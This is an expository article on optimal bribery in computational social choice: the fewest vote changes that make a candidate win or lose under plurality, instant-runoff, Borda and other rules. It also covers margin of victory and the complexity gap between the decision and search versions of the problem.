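# Optimal bribery in elections: the smallest number of votes that must change to make a candidate win or lose

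## Elections, voting rules and hard problems

Optimal bribery is the problem of finding the smallest number of votes in an election that would have to change for a chosen candidate to win, or to stop winning. It belongs to computational social choice, a field between computer science and economics that studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions and how much computation this takes. "Bribery" is a technical term here. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) began the study of the problem in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* and wrote that they did not mean to imply any moral failure by the people who take the bribes. The smallest number also measures how close an election was, even if no one considered tampering with it.

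### Votes and voting rules

The candidates in an election can be people, versions of a bill, or sums to spend on a new firehouse. A vote ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties, and a profile is the full list of votes, one for each voter. A voting rule takes a profile and returns the winner, or several winners if there is a tie. The number of votes is usually written *n* and the number of candidates *m*.

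The rules below ignore who cast which vote, so a table of how many voters chose each ranking holds everything they need. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, give this profile of eleven votes, simplified from one that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1788:

| | 4 voters | 3 voters | 2 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Peter | Paul | Paul | James |
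| Second | Paul | James | Peter | Peter |
| Third | James | Peter | James | Paul |

Scoring rules give fixed points for each position in a ranking, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Plurality gives one point for first place only, so Paul wins with 5 points to Peter's 4 and James's 2. Veto gives one point for every position except the last, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Under *k*-approval, each of the top *k* positions earns one point. With *m* candidates, plurality is 1-approval and veto is (*m* − 1)-approval. The Borda rule gives *m* − 1 points for first place, *m* − 2 for second, and so on down to zero. Paul also wins under veto (9 points, against 8 for Peter and 5 for James) and under Borda (14, 12 and 7).

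In approval voting, each voter marks any number of candidates without ranking them, and the candidate with the most marks wins.

Two other rules work by elimination. Plurality with runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first places and elects whichever of them more voters prefer. Instant-runoff voting, which many papers call single transferable vote or STV, removes the candidate with the fewest first places, passes each of that candidate's votes to the next remaining candidate on the ballot, and repeats until one candidate is left. With only three candidates, the two rules do the same thing. Both eliminate James, his two votes pass to Peter, and Peter beats Paul 6 to 5.

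The last three rules compare candidates in pairs. In the table, 6 of the 11 voters rank Peter above Paul, and 6 rank him above James. A candidate who beats every rival in this way is a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival beaten, plus a fixed fraction of a point for each draw. Maximin scores each candidate by the smallest number of voters who rank that candidate above any one rival, and the highest score wins. Ranked pairs sorts the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts them one at a time, skipping any result that contradicts those already accepted. The accepted results form a ranking, and the candidate at the top wins. All three rules elect a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so all three elect Peter. The same eleven votes make Paul the winner under some rules and Peter under others, and the number of votes that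 must change to unseat a winner also depends on the rule.

An election may have no Condorcet winner. Suppose two more voters rank James first, Peter second and Paul third. Peter now beats Paul by 8 to 5, Paul beats James by 9 to 4, and James beats Peter by 7 to 6, which forms a cycle. Maximin still elects Peter, who gets 6 votes in his worst contest, compared with 5 for Paul and 4 for James in theirs. Ranked pairs accepts Paul over James, then Peter over Paul, and skips James over Peter because it would complete the cycle, so Peter wins again. Under Copeland's rule the three candidates tie because each beats one rival.

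### Ties

No voting rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can avoid ties entirely. If three voters have the rankings *a b c*, *b c a* and *c a b*, for example, such a rule cannot choose one candidate over the other two. If the rule also never elects someone whom every voter ranks below the same rival, it must produce a tie for some rankings whenever the number of voters is divisible by a whole number from 2 up to the number of candidates.

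Real elections break ties in different ways. A coin toss decided the 2013 mayoral election in San Teodoro, in the Philippines, while under the French electoral code, the older candidate wins. Theorists mostly use one of two conventions. The first breaks ties by a fixed order of the candidates, which treats them unequally but always yields a single winner. Unless otherwise noted, the worked examples break ties alphabetically, in favour of the earlier name, so James wins the thirteen-vote election under Copeland's rule. The second convention counts everyone tied for first place as a winner, or co-winner, so all three men would win that election. Faliszewski and colleagues use the co-winner convention by default, but say that essentially all their results also hold if the favoured candidate has to win alone. Early work on related problems mostly required a sole winner.

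The convention for ties can change the number of votes needed by one. Suppose Paul leads Peter by 6 to 4 in a two-candidate plurality election. If one of Paul's voters switches to Peter, the score is 5 to 5. That is enough if a co-winner counts as a winner, but if ties are broken alphabetically, Paul still wins and Peter needs a second voter to switch.

Under elimination rules, ties partway through the count can also change the winner. In the thirteen-vote election, Peter and James have 4 first places each and Paul has 5. If James goes out, Peter beats Paul by 8 to 5. If Peter goes out, Paul beats James by 9 to 4. Alphabetical tie-breaking keeps James in, so Paul wins. Brandt and colleagues mention two other treatments. One drops all the candidates tied for last at once, which also elects Paul. The other follows every possible order of elimination and declares a tie among all the candidates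 who win in at least one, which here are Peter and Paul.

### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how fast the running time grows as the input gets larger. They count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most proportional to some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time method answers correctly on every input. The question "Does Paul win under Borda?" is in P because adding up the points takes polynomial time.

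NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one may be slow. A standard example is whether a network of one-way links contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. A proposed trip is easy to check, but no fast method for finding one is known. Bribery is similar. If someone proposes 20 specific vote changes in an election with 100 voters, a recount quickly shows whether they work. Trying every possibility would take far too long, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 votes out of 100, even before counting the ways to change them. The number of possibilities doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because there may be a faster method, and for several voting rules there is.

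The evidence for hardness comes from reductions, which are fast procedures that translate every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast method for B would also give a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so P and NP would be the same class. Almost everyone in the field believes they differ, but nobody has proved it.

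One of the reductions that Brandt and colleagues present starts from the partition problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 3, 4, 5 and 6, which adds up to 18, can be turned into a veto election with candidates *a*, *b* and *c* in which votes carry different weights. One vote of weight 17 ranks *a* last. Four allied voters, with weights 6, 8, 10 and 12 (twice the original numbers), want *a* to win. They should never rank *a* last, so they must divide their total weight of 36 between last places for *b* and last places for *c*, and each of those two needs more than 17. The allies' weights are all even, so each needs at least 18, and therefore exactly 18. The allies can manage this because 6 + 12 = 8 + 10, or equivalently 3 + 6 = 4 + 5. If the original numbers had not split evenly, the allies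 would have failed. The same construction works for any list whose sum is even, so a fast method for planning such a vote would also be a fast method for partition.

The difficulty of a problem can depend on seemingly minor details, such as how ties are handled. Ranked pairs needs an order for majorities of equal size. If that order is fixed, the winner is quick to compute. But if a candidate counts as a winner whenever some ordering of the equal majorities puts that candidate on top, even deciding whether a given candidate wins is NP-complete.

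When the exact minimum is too hard to compute, one can look for a fast method that comes close. Such a method has approximation ratio *r* if its answer is always between the true minimum and *r* times that minimum. With a ratio of 2 and a true minimum of 10, the answer lies between 10 and 20. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed a voting rule closely related to bribery. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring names in the votes to become a Condorcet winner. Computing that number of swaps is NP-hard. For *m* candidates, there is a fast method with ratio 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*m* − 1), which is just under 3 for eleven candidates. Achieving a ratio better than some constant times the logarithm of *m* is also NP-hard. Even a method with a good ratio is unreliable for comparing candidates. If the true numbers for three candidates are 10,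 11 and 12, a method with ratio 2 may return 18, 16 and 14, which reverses their order.

### From manipulation to bribery

The study of bribery grew out of an older worry about manipulation, in which voters gain by misstating their preferences. For example, a plurality election has three voters and breaks ties alphabetically. The first voter ranks *a* first, the second ranks *b* first, and the third prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*. If the third voter is honest, all three candidates have one point and *a* wins the tie, which is the outcome this voter likes least. If the third voter ranks *b* first instead, *b* wins.

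The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that every voting rule that always names a single winner from three or more candidates and accepts any ranking as a vote has at least one of three defects. Either one fixed voter always gets his or her favourite, some candidate cannot win whatever the votes are, or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting his or her preferences. Hardly anyone would accept either of the first two defects, so reasonable rules of this kind can be manipulated. The theorem depends on the assumption that voters may have any ranking. Suppose instead that the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they lie to either side of his or her favourite. With an odd number of voters, electing the median voter's favourite then gives nobody a reason to lie.

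The theorem guarantees that opportunities for manipulation exist but leaves open how hard they are to find. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied that question for a single manipulator who knows every other vote and wants a particular candidate to win. They found a simple, fast procedure that works for many rules, including plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin. It ranks the favourite first, then fills each further place with any remaining candidate who can be put there without overtaking the favourite. If at some point no candidate fits, no vote can make the favourite win. The procedure fails for a variant of Copeland's rule that scores candidates by the Copeland scores of the rivals they beat, and they proved that the problem is NP-hard for that rule. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for instant-runoff voting. These researchers hoped that hardness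 might protect elections from manipulation, though NP-hardness only rules out a method that is fast on every input.

In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick turned to control, in which the organiser of the election changes who stands or who votes. Pliny the Younger, a Roman senator, described an early case in the year 105, when the Senate had to choose between acquitting a group of prisoners, banishing them and putting them to death. Acquittal had the most supporters but no majority. A senator who favoured harsh punishment withdrew the proposal of death, its supporters moved to banishment, and banishment won. Brandt and colleagues report that, under plurality, working out which voters to add or remove to make a candidate win is easy, but working out which candidates to add or remove is NP-hard.

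Faliszewski and colleagues followed in 2006 with a model of bribery, in which an outsider picks some of the voters and dictates their votes. The problem combines false votes, as in manipulation, with a choice of whom to influence, as in control. They also studied versions in which voters have different weights or charge different prices. In the simplest version, all voters have the same weight and price, and the outsider only needs to find the smallest number of voters to bribe.

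## The two minimums: making a candidate win and making a candidate lose

### The definition

Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, defined finding this smallest number as a separate problem, OPT-BRIBERY, with two forms. In the constructive form, the task is to find the smallest number of votes in a given profile that must change to make a favoured candidate the winner. In the destructive form, it is to find the smallest number that must change to stop a disfavoured candidate from winning. These numbers are called the constructive minimum and the destructive minimum. Most earlier work fixed a number *k* in advance and asked only whether *k* changes are enough.

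To write this as a formula, let *r* be a voting rule that always names one winner, and let *P* be a profile of *n* votes. For any profile *Q* that the same *n* voters could have cast, let *D*(*P*, *Q*) be the number of voters whose votes in *P* and *Q* differ. The constructive minimum for a candidate *c* and the destructive minimum against a candidate *d* are

con(*P*, *c*) = the smallest *D*(*P*, *Q*) over all *Q* with *r*(*Q*) = *c*

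des(*P*, *d*) = the smallest *D*(*P*, *Q*) over all *Q* with *r*(*Q*) ≠ *d*

*Q* has as many votes as *P*, so the briber cannot add or remove votes. Changing a vote can affect the result more than adding one. If Paul leads a plurality election by 6 to 4, one voter switching from Paul to Peter creates a tie, whereas Peter would need two new votes to draw level. Xia treats adding and deleting votes as separate problems.

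A changed vote can become any ranking. It adds one to *D* whether the voter swaps only their second and third choices or reverses the whole ranking. It also adds one no matter who the voter is, whereas in some of the versions that Faliszewski and colleagues studied, voters charge different prices.

The minimum is 0 if the goal already holds, because *Q* can then be *P* itself. Every losing candidate therefore has a destructive minimum of 0. If no profile *Q* gives the desired result, Xia sets the minimum to infinity. For example, if a rule always elects *d*, no number of changes can make anyone else win. Ordinary rules never give an infinite minimum, because the briber can change all *n* votes. Rothe notes in *Preference Aggregation by Voting* that this works under any reasonable rule with citizens' sovereignty, meaning that every candidate wins for at least one profile.

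Xia calls the person who makes the changes the "strategic individual", a term that also covers groups of manipulators and election organisers. "Strategic voter" would be less precise, because in OPT-BRIBERY this person changes other people's votes and need not have a vote. The voters whose votes change may dislike the result, unlike voters who change only their own votes to get an outcome they prefer. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko give several examples in *Swap Bribery*: a candidate may win voters over by campaigning, someone may bribe officials for access to ballots already cast, or an authority may correct random mistakes in the votes.

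The definition also assumes that the briber knows every vote. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) points out that a real briber usually has only partial information. The assumption is more natural after an election, when someone with the full electronic record wants to know how close the result was.

### One election under three rules

Rivest, Shen and Xia (2011), in *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, use an example with 29 votes:

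| | 10 voters | 15 voters | 4 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | A | A |
| Third | C | C | B |

B wins under plurality, instant-runoff voting and Borda, but the number of changes needed depends on the rule:

| | B no longer wins | A wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Borda | 1 | 1 | 11 |

To prove that a number is the minimum, one has to find a set of that many changes that works and show that no smaller set does.

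Under plurality, B has 15 points, A has 10 and C has 4. If three of B's voters put A first instead, A wins by 13 to 12. After two changes, A has at most 12 points and B has at least 13, so the smallest number of changes that makes A win is three. C has at most 6 points after two changes, so nobody can overtake B with fewer than three, and the destructive minimum, for making B lose, is also 3.

C can win if seven of B's voters put C first. C then has 11 points, A still has 10 and B has 8. After six changes, C has at most 10 points, and A and B together have at least 19, so one of them has at least 10 too. The best C can do is tie, for example with 10 points each for A and C and 9 for B, and alphabetical tie-breaking then elects A. If a tie counts as winning, C needs six changes. Five are too few because C would have at most 9 points, and A and B together would have at least 20.

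Under instant-runoff voting, C is eliminated first, C's four votes pass to A, and B beats A by 15 to 14. If one of B's voters moves A to the top, A wins by 15 to 14 instead. Since B wins if no votes change, 1 is both the constructive minimum for A and the destructive minimum against B. The briber has to change the vote of one of B's supporters. The other 14 voters already rank A above B, and changing one of their votes cannot defeat B, who has 15 of the 29 first places.

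C needs 11 changed votes to win under this rule. To win the last round, C must rank above the remaining opponent in at least 15 of the 29 votes. C now ranks above A in four votes and above B in the same four. Each changed vote adds at most one to either count, so ten changes bring C to at most 14. With 11 changes, C can be ranked first in 15 votes, a majority, and so is certain to win.

Under Borda, B has 40 points, A has 39 and C has 8. If one of B's voters swaps A and B, A leads 40 to 39, so again one change is enough to elect A and unseat B.

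The 29 votes give out 87 points in all, so C needs at least 30 to finish ahead of both rivals. C starts with 8 points and gains at most 2 from each changed vote, so at least 11 votes must change. Whether 11 are enough depends on how the changed votes rank A and B. If 11 of B's voters switch to C > B > A, C wins with 30 points to B's 29 and A's 28. If the same 11 voters switch to C > A > B, C still has 30 points, but A wins with 39. In both cases 15 of the 29 voters rank C first, so C would win under plurality or instant-runoff voting.

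C is closest to winning under plurality because A and B split the remaining votes, so 11 first places can beat rivals with 10 and 8. In the last round of an instant-runoff count, C faces only one opponent and needs a majority. Rules that use lower preferences help A, because C's four supporters all prefer A to B.

### Limits and prices on changes

Some models allow fewer kinds of change. Dorn, Krüger and Scharpfenecker (2015), in *Often harder than in the Constructive Case*, describe negative bribery, an idea of Faliszewski and colleagues. The briber can only redistribute votes among the other candidates, because asking voters to vote directly for the favoured one would be more conspicuous. In the plurality election above, a briber who favours A would have to move votes from B to C. After four moves, B still leads A by 11 to 10. A fifth move leaves A and B level at 10 and C at 9, and A wins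 the tie, so A needs 5 changes instead of 3. C cannot win, because C stays at 4 points while A and B share 25, so C's minimum is infinite.

Some bribery problems also limit how much each vote can change. *On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting* (2020) deals with elections in which voters choose a committee by approving any number of candidates. In one version, a bribed voter can add or remove at most *r* approvals. If *r* equals the number of candidates, the limit has no effect.

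In swap bribery, which Elkind and colleagues introduced, the briber pays for every swap of two neighbouring names in a vote, and the price can depend on the voter and on the two names. Shift bribery is a special case in which the only permitted swaps move the favoured candidate up. In both models, the cheapest plan may change more votes than necessary. Suppose every swap costs one and the briber wants C to win under Borda. C needs 22 more points and gains at most one per swap, so the price is at least 22. The plan above, in which 11 voters each move C up two places, costs exactly that. So does a plan that moves C up one place in all ten A > B > C votes and in ten of the B > A > C votes, and up two places in one more B > A > C vote. The first plan changes 11 votes and the second changes 21, and only the first is optimal when each changed vote costs one.

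### How the two minimums are linked

In the table of results, the number of changes that stop B from winning is always the smaller of the numbers for A and C. This holds for every rule that always names a single winner:

des(*P*, *d*) = the smallest con(*P*, *c*) over all candidates *c* other than *d*

The destructive minimum against *d* equals the smallest constructive minimum among *d*'s rivals. If *k* changes can make a rival *c* win, they also stop *d* from winning, because there is only one winner. The destructive minimum against *d* is therefore no larger than any rival's constructive minimum. Conversely, a smallest set of changes that stops *d* from winning must make some rival win, because the rule always picks a winner. At least one rival's constructive minimum is therefore no larger than the destructive minimum against *d*. If no rival can ever win, both minimums are infinite.

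The same reasoning applies to any set of acceptable winners. The minimum number of changes needed to elect someone from the set is the smallest constructive minimum among its members. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, make a similar argument for manipulation, where one can test the acceptable candidates one by one. They treat the two goals as extremes, with only one candidate worth anything to the manipulators in the constructive case and all candidates but one equally good in the destructive case. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, observe that people often care mainly about keeping one candidate from winning, and that this can be possible when choosing the winner is not.

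The equation cannot be used to work out the constructive minimums from the destructive ones. Under instant-runoff voting, the destructive minimum against B is 1, so some rival is one change from winning, but this does not show which one. The destructive minimums against A and C add no information, since both are 0 simply because neither candidate is winning. In fact, A needs one change to win and C needs 11.

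Given a fast method for the constructive minimum, one can find the destructive minimum for *d* by running the method for every other candidate and taking the lowest answer. With *m* candidates, this takes *m* − 1 runs. Dorn and colleagues study elections where this is impractical because each candidate is a combination of choices, such as a main dish, a side dish and a drink. Three choices with two options each give only eight possible meals, but 30 such choices give more than a billion. The equation still holds if there is a single winner, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Dorn and colleagues found many cases of this kind in which blocking a candidate is computationally harder than electing one, which is unusual for voting problems.

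If a rule can return several winners, the link between the two minimums depends on what counts as success. When Paul leads Peter by 6 to 4 under plurality, changing one vote makes Peter a co-winner and stops Paul from being the sole winner. Changing two makes Peter the sole winner and removes Paul from the winners. The equation holds if the destructive goal is to stop *d* from being the sole winner and the constructive goal is to make *c* at least a co-winner. Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* uses the same destructive goal but requires the favoured candidate to win alone, so the destructive minimum against Paul is 1 and the constructive minimum for Peter is 2.

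The equation can also fail if a rule sometimes names no winner. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note this possibility for the rule that elects the Condorcet winner and otherwise elects nobody. Suppose that Peter beats Paul by 8 to 5 and James by 7 to 6, while Paul beats James by 9 to 4. This happens, for example, if four voters rank Peter > Paul > James, three rank Paul > James > Peter, three rank James > Peter > Paul, two rank Paul > Peter > James and one ranks Peter > James > Paul. If the voter in the last group puts James above Peter, James beats Peter by 7 to 6 and there is no Condorcet winner, so one change is enough to stop Peter from winning. But Paul needs at least two more votes against Peter, and James needs at least three more against Paul, so no single change can elect either.

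### The margin of victory

The margin of victory is the smallest number of votes that must change for the winner to change. For a rule with a single winner, it is the destructive minimum against whoever is winning now:

MoV(*P*) = des(*P*, *r*(*P*))

In the 29-vote election, the margin is 3 under plurality and 1 under both instant-runoff voting and Borda. A margin is never 0, because the winner cannot change unless a vote does. By the equation above, it is also the number of vote changes the closest challenger needs to win. Blom, Teague and colleagues use the same definition for instant-runoff elections in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*.

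This margin differs from the lead usually reported in election results. B leads A by 5 votes under plurality, but each voter who switches from B to A reduces the lead by 2. The margin of victory is therefore 3, which is half the lead rounded up. If the lead is even, switching half that many votes produces only a tie, which may not be enough.

When several candidates can win together, Xia defines the margin as the smallest number of changes that alter the set of winners. Suppose Paul and Peter are tied at 5 to 5 and both count as winners. If one voter switches sides, there is a single winner, so the margin is 1. But if the goal is only to stop Paul from winning alone, the destructive minimum against him is 0, because he is already tied. The margin and the destructive minimum are guaranteed to be equal only under rules that always have a single winner.

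People also study the two problems for different reasons. Rivest and colleagues want the margin of victory to be easy to compute, because officials can use it to decide how many ballots to check after an election. They list high complexity as desirable for bribery, since it might discourage a briber.

For a given profile under a single-winner rule, the margin of victory is destructive OPT-BRIBERY with the current winner as the disfavoured candidate. Xia defines it separately because his main result is about profiles with randomly drawn votes. In destructive OPT-BRIBERY, the disfavoured candidate is fixed before the votes are drawn, whereas the margin of victory concerns whoever turns out to win. Suppose B is the disfavoured candidate under plurality. If the draw produces the 29-vote profile above, both the destructive minimum against B and the margin of victory are 3. If it produces the same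 profile with the names A and B exchanged, the margin of victory is still 3, but the destructive minimum against B is 0 because A wins.

Such zeros are common. Xia notes that when every ranking is equally likely and there are *m* candidates, the destructive minimum against a given candidate is 0 with probability about (*m* − 1)/*m* under common rules, or about two thirds with three candidates. The distribution of the margin of victory therefore does not follow directly from the distribution of the destructive minimum against one candidate, but it can be computed from the distributions for all the candidates. Under a single-winner rule, only the current winner can have a destructive minimum above 0, so for any *k* of at least 1, the probability that the margin of victory equals *k* is the sum, over all candidates, of the probability that the destructive minimum against that candidate equals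 *k*.

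## The yes-or-no question, the smallest number and the list of votes

### From a yes-or-no question to the minimum

Faliszewski and colleagues formally defined the decision version of bribery, which is a yes-or-no question. Given the candidates, the votes, a favoured candidate *p* and a whole number *k*, can *p* become a winner if at most *k* votes change? In the destructive form, the question is whether changing at most *k* votes can stop a disfavoured candidate from winning.

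The minimum is the smallest *k* for which the answer is yes. In the 29-vote plurality election, C needs seven changes to win, so the answer for C is no when *k* is 6 or less and yes when *k* is 7 or more. The answer stays yes as *k* grows because a briber who may change up to eight votes can choose to change only seven. This might not hold if the briber had to change exactly *k* votes instead of at most *k*. For example, if Peter leads Paul by 6 to 4, Peter wins with no changes but would lose if all ten voters had to switch.

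Because the answer changes only once, binary search finds the minimum quickly. C's minimum could be any of the 30 numbers from 0 to 29. The first question is whether 14 changes are enough. They are, so the minimum is at most 14. Seven are also enough, but three, five and six are not, so the minimum is 7. Each question roughly halves the range, so *n* votes need at most log₂(*n* + 1) questions, rounded up. For a million votes that is 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Twenty are still enough if the minimum might be infinite, which adds only one possibility.

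Trying every *k* in turn could take a million questions. That is still polynomial time if the input lists every ballot separately. But Faliszewski and colleagues also study inputs that list each ranking once, with the number of voters who chose it. A million voters can then be recorded in seven digits, so a method that needs a million steps is no longer fast relative to the length of the input. Binary search is fast with either kind of input.

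Conversely, anyone who knows the minimum can answer the decision version by comparing it with *k*. The two problems are therefore equally hard up to polynomial factors. If the decision version is NP-complete for some voting rule, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the minimum unless P = NP. The same argument works for destructive bribery, and for voters with different prices if *k* is a budget.

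Xia also defines a decision version of the margin of victory, which is to decide whether the margin is at most *k*. Under rules that can elect several winners, this question can be hard even when the destructive bribery question is easy. Reisch, Rothe and Schend show this in *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections* with a rule under which one particular candidate always wins. The other candidates compete in a cup, a knockout tournament with a fixed schedule in which the majority decides each match, and the winner of the cup shares the victory. With two or more candidates, nobody wins alone, so preventing a sole victory takes no changes. But the set of winners changes only when the cup has a different winner, and deciding whether *k* changes are enough for that is NP-complete.

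### Finding the votes to change

A briber who knows the minimum still needs to know which votes to change and what to change them to. The search version of the problem is to produce such a list, with at most *k* voters on it, or report that none exists. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, point out that a campaign manager typically wants an action that works, not just to know that one exists. A method for the search version also solves the decision version, which only requires a yes or no. It is less obvious whether a method for the decision version can help find the list.

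For many problems it can, and the standard example is satisfiability. The input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take the formula

(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*) and (not *x* or not *z*)

A yes-or-no method would report that a solution exists. To find one, we can set *x* to true and ask again. The formula now requires *z* to be both true and false, so the answer is no and *x* must be false. With *x* false and *y* true, the answer is yes, and *z* can take either value. This finds a solution with about one question per variable. Hemaspaandra (2018) explains in *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity* that complexity theory concentrates on yes-or-no questions because a similar method works for almost all natural problems.

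Answers to the yes-or-no question are enough to find a list of voters to delete. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton, 2012) describes a procedure that goes through the voters one at a time and checks whether deleting this voter and at most *k* − 1 others can make the favoured candidate win. If so, it deletes the voter and reduces *k* by one; otherwise it keeps the voter. Suppose A is the favoured candidate in the 29-vote plurality election and *k* is 5. Deleting five of B's voters leaves A and B level at 10, and A wins the tie. Deleting any of A's or C's voters would leave too few deletions for A to draw level with B, so the procedure keeps them all and deletes the first five of B's voters that it reaches. A similar procedure works for adding voters from a given pool. Both work under every voting system, including those for which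 finding the winner is slow.

These problems require choosing only which voters to remove or add, but a briber must also choose a new ranking for every voter on the list. A complete ranking can be tested by substituting it for the old vote and checking whether *k* − 1 further changes are enough. With three candidates, there are only six rankings to test for each voter, so this finds a successful list quickly. With 20 candidates, there are more than two billion billion. Filling in the ranking one place at a time would avoid testing them all, but a method for the decision version works only on complete rankings.

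Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that if P differs from NP ∩ coNP, as is widely believed, there are voting systems for which a fast method decides whether bribery can succeed, but no fast method finds which votes to change in every case where it can. This holds for both constructive and destructive bribery. These voting systems still have a fast method for finding the winners of an election.

### Puzzles that always have a solution

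A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. NP ∩ coNP contains the questions that are in both classes, such as whether a whole number *N* has a prime factor no larger than *t*. For *N* = 91 and *t* = 10, the factor 7 proves that the answer is yes. For *N* = 91 and *t* = 5, the full factorisation 7 × 13 proves that the answer is no, since fast tests can confirm that both factors are prime.

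If P were equal to NP ∩ coNP, a fast method would answer every question of this kind. Binary search on *t* would find the smallest prime factor of *N*, and repeating the process would find the others. RSA encryption depends on factoring large numbers being hard. If factoring is hard, P and NP ∩ coNP must differ. Assuming that they differ is at least as strong as assuming P ≠ NP, because NP ∩ coNP is part of NP.

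The proof uses a result that Allan Borodin and Alan Demers published in a technical report in 1976. If P differs from NP ∩ coNP, there is a set of formulas whose members are easy to recognise and all have solutions, but no fast method solves all of them. Factoring, if it is hard, gives an example. For each *N* and *t*, there is a formula whose solutions are proofs that *N* has a prime factor no larger than *t* or proofs that it has none, with the first variable indicating which. One of the two proofs always exists, so the formula always has a solution. A computer can recognise such a formula from its form, without solving it, but anyone who solves it can tell from the first variable whether *N* has a prime factor no larger than *t*.

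Setting the variables one at a time fails on these puzzles. Once the first variable is set to true, the formula has a solution only if *N* has a small enough factor. A solution is no longer guaranteed, and deciding whether one exists is as hard as the original factoring question.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn these puzzles into elections. In their constructive system, the candidates' names are strings of zeros and ones. The system sorts the names and joins their last digits into a longer string. If this string encodes one of the puzzles, the system treats each vote as an attempt to solve it, and the first choice of every voter who succeeds wins. If the string does not encode one of the puzzles, or if no voter solves it, nobody wins.

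To turn a ranking into an attempted solution, the system gives each candidate the value true or false, alternating down the sorted list of names. It then reads these values from the bottom of the ranking upwards. Suppose there are eight candidates, called *a* to *h* for short, so that *a*, *c*, *e* and *g* stand for true and the others for false. If the puzzle has three variables and the solution is true, false, true, a voter who wants *c* to win can submit

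*c* > *d* > *f* > *g* > *h* > *e* > *b* > *a*

Read upwards, the last three candidates are *a*, *b* and *e*, which encode the solution. With *m* candidates, the system reads at most the bottom *m*/2 − 1 places, rounded down. This leaves enough candidates of each kind to write any solution with any candidate at the top. The formulas are encoded so that these places are enough for all the variables.

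In an election with one voter, whose vote the briber can change, it is easy to decide whether a candidate *p* can win. If the names encode one of the puzzles, *p* can win, because the puzzle has a solution and the voter can submit it with *p* at the top. Otherwise, *p* cannot win. The minimum number of changed votes is just as easy to compute. It is 0 if *p* already wins, 1 if *p* does not win but the names encode a puzzle, and infinite otherwise. The minimum is the same with more voters, because one correct solution is always enough.

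Finding the new vote, however, means solving the puzzle. If a fast method could always find it, one could take any puzzle in the set, create candidates whose names encode it, add one voter with an arbitrary ranking, and run the method. The resulting vote would contain a solution, or the original vote would already contain one if *p* won from the start. This would be a fast method for solving every puzzle in the set, which contradicts Borodin and Demers's result.

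The destructive proof uses a slightly different system. If the names encode a puzzle and no vote solves it, every candidate wins. Otherwise, nobody wins. Changing one vote can therefore always stop a disfavoured candidate from winning, but the briber again has to solve the puzzle to find that vote.

### Does the gap matter for ordinary rules?

The proofs use voting systems in which the result depends on how the candidates' names are spelled. Hemaspaandra concedes that these systems are "likely not very natural", although the bribery problem itself is the standard one. Hemaspaandra and colleagues observe that nearly all papers that give fast methods for deciding whether an attack can succeed also give fast methods for carrying it out.

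The gap also cannot occur for a rule whose decision version is NP-complete, provided that the winner can be found quickly. The statement "these changes make *p* win" can be written as a logical formula, and setting its variables one at a time produces the changes. Each step requires checking whether a formula has a solution. Because bribery is NP-complete for the rule, a reduction turns this check into a yes-or-no question about bribery. A fast method for the decision version would therefore give a fast method for finding the votes to change.

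Another objection is that a problem with no fast method that always works can still be easy in nearly all cases. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a partial answer. Suppose that for some question in NP ∩ coNP, every fast method gets at least *f*(*n*) of the inputs of length up to *n* wrong, for infinitely many *n*. Then there is a voting system and a positive constant ε for which deciding about bribery is easy, but every fast search method fails on at least *f*(*n*^ε) inputs of length up to *n*, for infinitely many *n*. The proof turns different hard inputs into different elections, so their number does not shrink, but the elections may be longer than the original inputs. The failures guaranteed by this result may still be a tiny share of all possible elections.

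Outside bribery, Carleton and colleagues studied pairs of control problems that always have the same yes-or-no answer, even though the organiser does something different in each. In principle, finding a successful action could still be easy in one problem and hard in the other. For every pair they examined, they found a fast way to turn a solution to one problem into a solution to the other, as long as the election's winner can be found quickly.

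### Is the margin exactly *k*?

If the margin of victory is exactly 20, then 20 changes can alter the result and 19 cannot. A list of 20 changes that work proves the first part, but proving the second requires ruling out every possible set of 19 changes.

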